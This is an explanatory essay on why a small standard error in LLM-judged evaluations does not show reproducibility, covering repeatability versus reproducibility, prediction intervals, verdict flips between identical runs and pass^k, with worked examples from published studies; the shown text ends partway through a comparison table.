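# Why a small standard error does not show that an LLM-judged result is reproducible

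## How an averaged judge score is made and where chance enters

In an LLM-judged evaluation, one large language model (LLM, a program that writes text one small piece at a time) marks the output of another. The marking model is usually called the judge, and it either scores an output or picks the better of two. Judges are useful because many tasks, such as replying tactfully to an angry customer, have no answer key, and human markers are expensive. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts the cost of a human judgment at five dollars and a model's at a cent or less. A judge can also write out reasons for its scores, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

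A typical evaluation averages hundreds or thousands of these scores and reports the average with a standard error, which estimates how far the average would move by chance. A small standard error sometimes means that anyone who repeated the evaluation would get about the same result, as readers tend to conclude. Whether it does depends on what "repeated" means and which kinds of chance the standard error includes.

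### From prompts to one number

Suppose a company wants to know how well its support assistant answers customers. The evaluator picks N = 100 prompts, a prompt being the text that the assistant receives. The assistant answers each prompt K = 4 times. Each answer is a generation, meaning one output sampled from the evaluated model for one prompt. The judge then scores each generation M = 2 times, and each of those requests is a judge call. That makes 400 generations and 800 scores. Writing $y_{ijl}$ for the score from judge call $l$ on generation $j$ of prompt $i$, the reported result is

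$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{NKM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{l=1}^{M} y_{ijl}$$

One complete execution of all this, from prompts to final average, is a run.

The cheapest design sets K and M to 1. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses K = 3 and M = 3: its evaluators collect three responses to each question from every system and grade each response three times, which gives nine gradings per question. (Each grading there is itself the majority verdict of three judges.)

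Papers use different letters for these layers, and one of the differences can mislead readers. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same layers, but its K is the number of different judges that score each generation, whereas M, as defined above, counts repeat calls to a single judge. Calling five judges once each is quite a different experiment from calling one judge five times, even though both produce five scores per generation.

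The output of a judge call depends on the format. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and returns a number. *SCAN* (2025) writes this as a function that takes the prompt, the response and the judge's instructions and returns a score. The evaluator chooses the scale. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses a scale from 1 to 10, while the one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses 0 to 100 and requires a single integer with no explanation.

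In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and returns a verdict of A, B or, if the rules allow it, a tie. Evaluators commonly count a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half. The average is then a win rate, and the arithmetic below applies to it unchanged. A judge may favour whichever response comes first, so *PersEvalBench* (2026) shows its judges each pair in both orders and averages the two results. Each verdict also depends on two generations, one from each system, so random variation from sampling enters twice. Comparing every pair takes many more judgments as systems are added, since ten systems make 45 pairs.

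In either format, the evaluator can give the judge a reference answer for comparison, which is mostly useful for factual questions that the judge may get wrong without one.

### How a model picks each token

Both the assistant and the judge produce text token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them. The temperature T is the decoding setting that flattens or sharpens those probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

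$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In an invented example, the assistant has written "Mixing these two cleaning products is" and only three tokens could come next, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risky | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 99.995% |
| usually | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0.005% |
| safe | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | practically 0 |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the T = 1 column. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and the exponentials become 54.6, 7.39 and 1. The odds of "risky" over "usually" rise from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1, which is 2.7 squared (before rounding). Halving the temperature always squares the odds between two tokens and never changes which is more likely.

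At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, because greedy decoding yields one output even when the second most probable token was nearly as probable.

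One sampled token can change the rest of the answer considerably, because the model appends it to the text and computes the next logits from the longer text. At T = 1, about one generation in eleven begins with "safe" and continues from there, and the judge then scores a very different answer to the same question.

The judge generates its score in the same way. If its probabilities are split between "7" and "8" when it picks the score, two calls on an identical generation can return a 7 and an 8. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* starts from this variation and treats the score of each prompt-response pair as a random quantity with its own mean and variance.

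### The mean and its standard error

Suppose an evaluator generates one response to each of four prompts and has an LLM judge score each response once. The scores are 6, 8, 7 and 9, so the mean is 7.5.

The scores differ from that mean by −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The squares of these differences sum to 5, and dividing by n − 1 = 3 gives the variance, 1.67. The divisor is 3 rather than 4 because scores sit slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, and the smaller divisor corrects for this. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, s = 1.29, which is the typical distance of scores from their mean, in the same units as the scores.

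The standard error of the mean, for n independent scores, is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which here comes to 1.29 / 2 = 0.65. It is the estimated standard deviation of the mean itself over hypothetical repeats of the sampling that produced it. "Hypothetical" deserves some stress, because nobody has to run anything twice to compute a standard error. The evaluator infers it from the spread inside a single run.

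If the evaluator collects 400 independent scores with the same spread, the standard deviation stays at about 1.29, but the standard error drops to 1.29 / 20 = 0.065. Quadrupling the number of scores halves the standard error, and judge calls cost a cent or less, so almost anyone can afford enough of them to make it very small.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error in parentheses next to the mean. It calculates the usual 95% confidence interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 400 scores, that gives 7.5 ± 0.13. The standard error has a simpler formula when every result is 1 or 0, as with pairwise verdicts without ties. For example, a win rate of 60% over 400 independent comparisons has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/400}$, or about 2.4 percentage points.

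The formula requires independent scores. The support assistant's 800 scores are not independent, because they come in groups of eight that share a prompt, and a hard prompt lowers all eight. Miller's remedy is to average the scores for each prompt and apply the formula to those averages, so that n is 100 instead of 800.

### Where chance enters

If the evaluator had picked a different hundred customer questions, the average would have been somewhat different. Miller's analysis treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and the standard error then describes how well the average estimates performance on that pool. An evaluator might instead care only about these hundred questions, in which case the choice of questions is no longer a source of chance. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark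 accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

Generation is the next point of entry, through the token draws described above. Then comes the judge call, with token draws of its own.

All 800 scores share everything else about the run, including the judge model, the wording of its instructions, the temperature setting, and whichever version of each model the provider was serving that day. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, lists "API version drift" among the sources of inconsistency (an API is the interface through which outsiders send requests to a provider's model). *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware nondeterminism, meaning that the same computation can give slightly different results because of the machines running it.

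Some of these shared conditions arise by chance, while others are chosen. Messing's statistical model makes this distinction by treating test items and prompt wordings as random draws from a larger supply, and the judge model and temperature as fixed, because evaluators usually choose judges deliberately. That seems to describe practice accurately, but it leaves unknown how the result would differ under a judge that someone else might just as reasonably have picked.

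A small equation keeps the sources apart. Zhu and colleagues write each score as a grand mean plus one term per source. Adapted to a single judge called M times, with a term added for the run, it reads

$$y_{ijl} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + c_{ijl} + r$$

Here μ is the long-run average for this set-up, $a_i$ is how much easier or harder prompt $i$ is than most, $b_{ij}$ is how far this generation falls above or below the model's usual answer to that prompt, and $c_{ijl}$ is the random variation in this judge call. The last term, r, is the run effect, which differs from run to run. It has no subscript because it shifts every score in a run by the same amount.

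A score of 8 might consist of a long-run average of 7.0, plus 1.2 for an easy prompt, minus 0.5 for a weak generation, plus 0.2 for a judge call that scored high, plus 0.1 for the run. The evaluator sees only the 8. By repeating generations and judge calls, the evaluator can estimate how much of the spread in scores comes from prompts, generations and judge calls, but repeats within a single run can't be used to estimate the effect of the run itself.

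Zhu and colleagues' equation also includes a constant for how lenient or strict the judge is compared with the rest of the panel. With only one judge, there is no panel to compare it with, so the constant becomes part of μ.

### Two kinds of "again"

ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) defines precision as how closely independent results agree under stated conditions, and describes two extremes. Repeatability is precision when the same operator applies the same method to identical items, in the same place with the same equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when the method and the items stay the same but the laboratory, the operator and the equipment differ. ISO expects the least variability under repeatability conditions and the most under reproducibility conditions, and allows for intermediate cases. Neither term refers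 to correctness, so a judge that gives every answer two points too many can be perfectly repeatable.

The International Vocabulary of Metrology makes the same distinction a little more loosely. Its publisher, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), lets the measurement procedure change too under reproducibility conditions, and asks people to specify which conditions they changed and which they kept the same. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps both terms.

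Computer scientists use the words differently, and inconsistently. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces one tradition to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same data and getting the same output. A metrologist would put that much closer to repeatability. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results hold up, at first used "reproduced" for results that a different team had obtained with independently developed materials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the labels. "Results Reproduced" now means that a different team got the result with the original team's materials, and "Results Replicated" means that a different team got it with its own. A "reproduced" badge from 2019 therefore means something different from one awarded in 2021.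 ACM's "repeatability" still means the same team with the same set-up, which agrees with the metrologists' usage.

The ACM definitions don't cover probably the most common case in judged evaluations, where the same team reruns the same prompts with a different judge. Belz (2021) covers it in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* by applying the metrological definitions to language software and describing every measurement by a list of conditions, each with a value. Agreement between results is called repeatability if all the values match and reproducibility if at least one differs. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls these "reproducibility under same conditions" and "reproducibility under varied conditions".

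From here on, the terms follow Belz's usage. Repeatability is how close results are when the same set-up is run again, with the same prompts, evaluated model, judge, instructions and settings. Reproducibility across set-ups is how close results are when the judge, prompt wording, model version or laboratory changes. The qualifier "across set-ups" is there because "reproducibility" alone has been used to mean too many things. An evaluator can't always tell which of the two is being measured. If a provider updates the judge model but keeps its name, an evaluator who runs the identical script a month later has changed the set-up without knowing it.

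## What a small standard error says about a second run

The reasoning that leads from a small standard error to a reproducible result usually goes unstated. Written out, it looks like this:

1. The reported score is a mean over many samples.
2. Its standard error is small.
3. A small standard error means that the mean would change little if someone drew the samples again in the same way.
4. So the result is reproducible.

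Steps 1 and 2 are facts about a run, and step 3 is true if the scores are independent. Step 4 doesn't follow, because it drops the condition "in the same way" and replaces "the mean" with "the result". "The result" could mean anything a reader took away from the evaluation, including how the assistant will respond to the next customer.

### How far apart two means fall

Suppose the evaluator of the support assistant runs the whole evaluation again. The second run draws afresh from everything the first run drew from, which means new prompts from the same supply, new generations and new judge calls. Nothing else changes, and both runs have the same number of independent scores. Each mean then varies around the same long-run average μ with a variance of SE². The variances of independent quantities add, even when one quantity is subtracted from the other, so

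$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_2 - \bar{y}_1) = SE^2 + SE^2 = 2\,SE^2$$

and the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × SE, or about 1.41 standard errors. The two means tend to be further from each other than either is from μ, because both miss μ and they miss it independently.

The second mean falls inside the first run's 95% confidence interval if the two means differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.96/√2 = 1.386 of the difference's own standard deviations. Means of many scores nearly follow a normal distribution even when the scores themselves don't (this is the central limit theorem). With Z standing for a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1,

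$$P(|\bar{y}_2 - \bar{y}_1| < 1.96\,SE) = P(|Z| < 1.386) = 0.834$$

About one repeat in six lands outside the original 95% interval even when nothing has gone wrong. If the error bars extend one standard error either side, the chance that a repeat lands inside them is P(|Z| < 0.707), or 52%. Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, compares that to a coin toss.

The 95% describes how often such intervals contain μ, which is fixed. The next run's mean also varies, so the 95% does not apply to it. A confidence interval is meant only to locate μ, but someone who asks whether a result would reproduce is asking about that next mean.

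The 83.4% is an average, and Lakens (2016) stresses that the chance of capturing the next mean depends on which interval the evaluator got. If the first mean equals μ, its interval will contain 95% of later means, but if it is two standard errors away from μ, the interval will contain only 48%. The evaluator can't tell from a single run how far its mean is from μ. Cumming and Maillardet calculated the full distribution of these capture rates, and Cumming gives its median as 89.6%, so most intervals do better than the average and a few do much worse.

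Researchers tend to overestimate how often a repeat mean will fall inside a 95% interval. Cumming describes an internet study in which he, Williams and Fidler showed a mean and its interval to people who had published in leading journals in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine, and asked them to mark where ten repeat means might plausibly fall. Most seemed to believe that a 95% interval catches about 95% of repeat means. The actual miss rate is more than three times the 5% this implies.

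The range that does catch the next mean 95% of the time is a prediction interval. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, calculate it as

$$\bar{x} \pm t\, s\, \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}}$$

They ran whole benchmarks up to 30 times, so their n is the number of runs so far, s is the standard deviation of the run averages, and n′ is the number of future runs to average. The multiplier t is close to 2 when n is large, but it is 4.3 for three runs, because three runs give only a rough estimate of s. Unlike an ordinary standard error, their s is measured from actual repeated runs.

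The formula also works with independent scores in place of runs. The previous section's example had 400 scores with a standard deviation of 1.29, which gave a confidence interval of 7.5 ± 0.13. The prediction interval for the mean of another 400 scores is 7.5 ± 0.18. If the second evaluator collects only 100 scores, the prediction interval widens to ± 0.28, and the original confidence interval would contain the new mean only about 62% of the time.

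Few people would care about the difference between 0.13 and 0.18 on a ten-point scale, so Step 3 needs only a small correction. When the standard error is small and the conditions hold, a second mean will be close to the first, though not quite as close as most people assume.

### A steady mean over very different outputs

Even if a second mean is close to 7.5, the next answer may not score close to 7.5. The standard deviation, not the standard error, measures how much individual scores vary. Biomedical papers often report one or the other next to the mean. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) reports that clinical articles mostly give the standard deviation and basic science papers mostly give the standard error.

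Medical researchers have often confused the standard error with the standard deviation. *High Incorrect Use of the Standard Error of the Mean (SEM)* (2014) documents the problem in three cardiovascular journals. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (2025) lists it among the most common data-entry errors in pooling the results of several studies. The standard error is always the smaller of the two, and *Reporting Characteristics in Sports Nutrition* (2018) warns that it therefore leads readers to underestimate how much individuals vary.

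That mistake grows with the sample size. In a trial with 100 patients, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. In an evaluation with 10,000 independent outputs, it is a hundredth, so a reader who takes it for the spread of the outputs will underestimate that spread by a factor of 100. LLM-judged evaluations are probably more exposed to this confusion than most medical studies, because generating an output costs less than enrolling a patient and samples can therefore be larger.

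A mean can be highly repeatable even when individual answers vary widely. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 100, and half of the assistant's answers score 0 while the other half score 100. The mean and standard deviation are both 50. With 2,500 independent answers, the standard error is 50/√2500 = 1, so a second run of the same size will give a mean within 2.8 points of the first 95% of the time. Yet no answer scores near 50, and if two customers each get one answer, half the time one answer will score 0 and the other 100.

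An assistant whose every answer deserved exactly 50 would have the same mean, but its owner would want to do something quite different about it. The standard deviation distinguishes the two assistants better than the standard error, which becomes small for both with enough samples. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can't exceed 50 (except slightly, because of dividing by n − 1), and it reaches 50 only when half the scores are 0 and half are 100, so a reader who sees "mean 50, standard deviation 50" can work out the whole distribution.

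The other case concerns a rare behaviour. Suppose that an evaluator asks the assistant the same question about mixing two cleaning products 10,000 times, and that in 10% of the answers it wrongly calls the mixture safe. The standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 percentage points. The evaluator reports the finding to a manager, who opens the assistant, asks the question once and gets a correct warning. This will happen nine times out of ten. The manager may conclude that the finding doesn't reproduce, but a correct answer was nearly as likely under the reported rate (90%) as it would be if the assistant never made the mistake (100%), so the demonstration is barely evidence either way.

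Individual answers vary even though the rate is highly repeatable, so ten attempts would still show no dangerous answer 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35). It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A developer who changes the assistant's instructions and then gets ten good answers in ten tries could therefore declare the problem fixed when the rate has not changed.

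### What "in the same way" requires

Cumming derives his figures for exact repetitions, each with a new random sample from the same population. He warns that real repeats will vary more because the time, the people and small details of procedure differ. A standard error calculated from one run can't include this extra variation. A run effect that raises all 800 of the support assistant's scores by half a point doesn't change the standard error. Nor does the standard error measure how a stricter judge would have scored the same answers.

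The standard error can also overstate how much two runs will differ. If the first evaluator computes it as if the prompts were a random draw, but the second evaluator reuses the same prompts, the two means will usually differ by less than √2 standard errors.

Blackwell and colleagues found two set-ups that looked the same but apparently differed. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125, an OpenAI model from early 2024, 100 simple questions about compass directions, such as which way someone watching the sunset is facing. The questions have right answers, so there was no judge to add noise. They ran the set 90 times each through Microsoft's Azure service and OpenAI's own, with the temperature at 0 and the same random seed. The documentation suggested that both services offered the same version of the model.

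The mean score was 0.833 through Azure and 0.840 through OpenAI. If the two services had been equivalent, a gap at least that large would have arisen only about 1.3% of the time. The gap is less than one question in a hundred, so it wouldn't matter for most purposes. But more runs through Azure would have reduced the standard error without bringing the estimate any closer to 0.840, and someone repeating the evaluation through OpenAI could not have predicted the gap from that standard error.

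### Two published versions of the argument

Some papers about judges make this inference, or something close to it. One example is in an appendix to *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well judges assess plans for using software tools. In each record, a model proposes a sequence of tool calls for a user's request. The judge marks the plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects: the choice of tools, the parameters, the order and the coverage of the request. A fixed program scores the same aspects against a known correct plan. The judge's alignment on a record is 100 points minus its average distance from the program's scores, and the published figures are average alignments over thousands of records.

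Verma and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B judge plans from Llama-3.3-70B at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. For medium-difficulty requests, with the correct plan shown to the judge, alignment was 93.5%, 93.4% and 92.9%. This 0.6-point spread was the largest for this pair of models, tied with one other condition. In the appendix, they take 0.6 points as an upper bound on how much a judge varies from run to run. They then argue that, by the central limit theorem, a 0.6-point spread "at record level" shrinks to far below 0.1 points in the average.

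Each of the three percentages is a mean over about 3,770 records, so the 0.6 already reflects that averaging. Dividing it by the square root of 3,770, which would give 0.01, counts the averaging twice. Individual records move in much bigger steps. If the judge changes one of its four marks by half a point, the record's alignment can move by 12.5 points.

The three passes were not repeats either. Each used a different temperature, so the spread mixes the effect of temperature with chance, and three passes can't set an upper bound on what a fourth would show. Qwen3-32B was also not one of the study's six main judges, although the passage uses it to reassure readers about GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (A second test used GPT-OSS-120B, which was one of the six, and found a spread of at most 0.25 points.)

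The conclusion about the average may still be right. Suppose that one record in ten contains a single mark on which the judge is effectively tossing a coin, worth 12.5 points of that record's alignment. That makes 377 uncertain records, each with a standard deviation of 6.25 points. If the tosses are independent, the standard deviation of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sqrt{377} \times 6.25}{3770} = 0.03 \text{ points}$$

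which is indeed far below 0.1. But about 190 records would then get a different mark in a second run, under an average that hardly moved. And if chance in the judge calls moves the average by only a few hundredths of a point, it can't explain a spread of 0.6. Temperature, or something else that shifts many records together, would have to be responsible, and adding records doesn't average that away.

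Verma and colleagues show that, for one judge and one generator in 2026, the average stayed within 0.6 points across three temperatures. This is decent evidence that the mean is steady, and 0.6 is the number to quote for it. By comparison, replacing the judge's structured instructions with free-form ones lowered alignment for the same pair by 4.8 to 6.5 points when the judge could see the correct plan. Verma and colleagues plan to run each judge twice on a subset of records and count the verdicts that change, which would directly measure what they try to infer in the appendix.

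Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, make a more careful argument and support it with actual repeats. Their benchmark has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs of answers per question. The judge compares every pair in both orders, which takes 19,500 calls. Their main measure is the share of pairs for which its judgment of the two answers changes when their order is swapped, so a perfectly consistent judge would score 0.

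They first estimate how often a verdict strays from the judge's usual one. They put 800 pairs to a judge 20 times each, took the most frequent verdict on each pair as the usual one, and concluded that a new verdict would match it at least 97% of the time. If X is the number of stray verdicts among the 30 for one question, and each strays independently with a probability of 3%, then

$$E[X^2] = 30(0.03)(0.97) + (30 \times 0.03)^2 = 1.683$$

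One stray verdict can change the outcome for at most one of the 15 pairs, so the variance of a question's score is at most 1.683/15², or 0.0075. Averaging over 650 questions divides that bound by 650, giving about 0.0000115, or a standard deviation of 0.0034. The paper concludes from this that its measures are highly robust to the judges' randomness.

The assumption that stray verdicts are spread evenly is weak, but this matters little. The 97% is an average over pairs, and strays could well cluster in questions whose answers are hard to tell apart. Even with the worst possible clustering, a 3% stray rate keeps the standard deviation of the overall score below 0.01, as long as the questions remain independent of each other.

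Feng and colleagues also ran the benchmark ten times with each of two judges, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B (both 2507 versions, from 2025). The standard deviations of the ten overall scores were about 0.0015 and 0.0026, well within the bound. This is better evidence than the derivation, because ten runs would have shown at least some of the disturbances that shift a whole run. The test covers only two judges from one family, but the score clearly repeats for both.

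The individual verdicts can vary much more. At a 3% stray rate, about 585 of the 19,500 verdicts can differ from the judge's usual answer in any one run, and up to 1,170 can differ between two runs.

A number can also be steady because the judge has a consistent bias. On the harder set of answers, Qwen3-4B contradicted itself on 38.8% of pairs. Stray verdicts at a rate of 3% could account for at most 6 percentage points of that, so most of the contradictions must come from something systematic, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Feng and colleagues say clearly that the judges are unreliable, and they claim robustness for the measure. But their repeats don't support their claim that the low variance shows the measure capturing "the fundamental reasoning patterns of the judge model", because a fixed preference for the first answer would repeat just as consistently.

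## Stable averages with unstable individual verdicts

About 190 marks could have changed without showing in Verma and colleagues' average, and up to 1,170 verdicts could have changed without showing in Feng and colleagues', but both figures are estimates. Yorke (2026) counted such changes directly in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. A flip is a change of verdict on the same item between two runs of the same set-up.

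### One judge, three identical runs

Yorke took 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark that compares models on difficult requests. Each prompt had one fixed answer from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, giving one of five verdicts each time. Yorke coded the verdicts from −2 (o3-mini significantly better) to 2 (GPT-4.1 mini significantly better) and averaged the two scores for each prompt. A positive average is a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one is a loss, and zero is a tie. The overall score is the mean over all prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so 50 means the two models are level.

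In October 2026, Yorke ran this three times on the same day, at temperature 0 and with the judge pinned to a dated version. Since the prompts and answers never changed, only the judge calls could differ. The three scores were close, at 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, but about 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between any two runs.

The first two runs differed on 105 prompts, with 56 outcomes moving toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini. The score rose by 1.2 points, compared with the rise of about 5.3 points that would have occurred if all 105 had moved one step toward GPT-4.1 mini.

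Most of these flips were into or out of a tie. Only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. Yorke also used one run to measure how strongly the judge preferred either answer, and the other two to count flips:

| Strength of preference (0 to 2) | Prompts that flipped |
|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

The scoring rule accounts for part of the flip rate. It counts an average of half a point as a win, so a model wins even if the judge slightly preferred it in one order and rated the answers equal in the other. Treating half-point scores as ties lowers the flip rate only from 21.2% to 19.3%.

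The 21.2% is probably high for judged comparisons in general, because Yorke deliberately chose two models that score close to 50% against each other, which produces many close calls. Yorke also tested only one main judge on one benchmark. GPT-4.1 changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes on a rerun when it reasoned first, but only 2.0% to 7.0% when told to give only a verdict. This difference does not show that verdict-only answers are more accurate, since Yorke had almost no known correct answers to check the verdicts against.

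### Why the changes cancel

If we ignore ties and the judge names system A the winner on an item with probability p, the chance that A wins in the first run and loses in the second is p(1 − p). The chance of the reverse is the same. Even if A wins an item 90% of the time, the verdict flips in 18% of pairs of runs, 9% in each direction. So when the set-up is identical, flips in opposite directions should cancel on average.

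The total flip probability is f = 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. That fits Yorke's finding that flips cluster near ties.

Now take n items that each flip with probability f, half the time in each direction, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. An item's score changes by +1 with probability f/2, by −1 with probability f/2, and otherwise not at all. Its average change is 0 and its variance is f. If the items flip independently, the number of flips averages nf, and the standard deviation of the change in the win rate is

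$$SD(\text{change}) = \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

With f = 20%, this gives:

| Items | Expected flips | Standard deviation of the change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 100 | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.45 points |

The number of flips grows in proportion to n, but the difference between the number of flips in each direction typically grows only with the square root of n. Adding items therefore makes the average more stable without making any single verdict more reliable. For 105 flips, a difference of about √105, or 10, would be typical, and Yorke's was 7.

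A flip into or out of a tie moves the score half as much as a full reversal, or less on Yorke's five-step scale. If each flip on that scale moves a prompt by one step (25 points out of 100), the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. The actual gaps between runs were 1.2, 0.7 and 0.5 points. Some of the extra movement must come from prompts where the judge's preference became stronger or weaker without changing the winner.

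The stability of the average depends heavily on the assumption that verdicts flip independently. If something made the judge favor one system throughout a run, most of the flips would go in that system's favor and the average would shift too.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses the same formula to compare language models with compressed versions of themselves on questions with known answers. In one extreme case with 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, so accuracy stayed the same even though about a third of the answers changed. Of the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected, 145 had exactly equal accuracy, and 128 of those contained changed answers.

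The symmetry argument doesn't cover compression, because the two models are different. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which studied the same effect earlier, found the balance hard to explain, because on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a changed wrong answer has only one chance in three of becoming right. Rewording the questions can have a similar effect. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found that accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points when questions were paraphrased, while up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong.

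### Uses of the mean and uses of single verdicts

Comparing two systems overall requires only the mean, so flips that cancel out do little harm. But evaluators often keep the verdicts and use them individually. Yorke lists several such uses where flips would matter, though these are untested hypotheses.

Safety review depends on individual verdicts as well as averages. Suppose a judge screens the same 1,000 answers twice, and 50 of them are borderline cases that it flags half the time. Each run will flag about 25 of the 50, so the total will look steady. But only 12 or 13 will be flagged in both runs, and about as many will be flagged in neither. A reviewer who reads only the flagged answers will therefore see a substantially different set of borderline cases depending on the run.

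Regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work, have a similar problem. Suppose the support assistant has a 98% chance of passing each of 200 test prompts. Its average will stay within a point or two of 98%, but the four or so prompts that fail will hardly ever be the same ones from run to run. If every prompt must pass, the assistant will pass the whole test less than 2% of the time (0.98 to the power of 200), even if the update did no damage. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% for regression tests. That seems right, but the threshold has to allow for the failures that an unchanged assistant would produce.

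Developers can't rely on the average alone, because an update that improves a model overall can still make it worse on some tasks. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 correctly answered the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares Qwen-3.8-27B before and after further training on business tasks. In banking support, the mean pass rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Of the 104 tasks, 69 improved, 28 got worse and 7 stayed the same, but only 46 of the 97 changes were large enough to distinguish from chance.

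*Beyond the Mean* (2026) separates damage from chance with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than the test's own error. The index divides the change in a score by the standard error of the difference, and the usual threshold is 1.96. For example, if the assistant succeeds on a prompt in 9 of 10 attempts before an update and 6 of 10 after it, the difference is 0.3 and its standard error is about 0.18. The index is then about 1.7, below the threshold, so even this drop could be chance. A single pass before the update and a single failure after it would be much weaker evidence of damage.

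When individual answers are judged against a pass mark, only the verdicts on answers near the mark are unstable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion, in five identical passes over a set of chemistry answers. In one configuration, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.36 points, but 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once. The average probability for each of these verdicts was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off, so an evaluator with access to the probabilities knows which verdicts to check again.

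Developers also use verdicts as preference labels, training a model on many pairs in which a judge has marked one answer as better. This is perhaps the mildest case, because training on thousands of labels averages out some of the random flips. A single label can still be badly wrong. One of Yorke's prompts was a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both answers. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three examples and o3-mini's passed all three. In May 2026 the judge gave the failing program a decisive win, and in August it reversed that verdict under the same instructions. (The August run used the same model name but not a pinned version, so the judge itself may have changed.)

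### When every attempt has to succeed

A customer who asks the support assistant for a refund cares whether that request succeeds, and a company that handles the same kind of request every day cares whether it succeeds every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"). It is the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If task $i$ has success probability $p_i$, then pass^k for N tasks is

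$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k$$

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. At k = 1 both equal the mean success rate. Two invented systems with two tasks each show how far they can separate after that:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| System B | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

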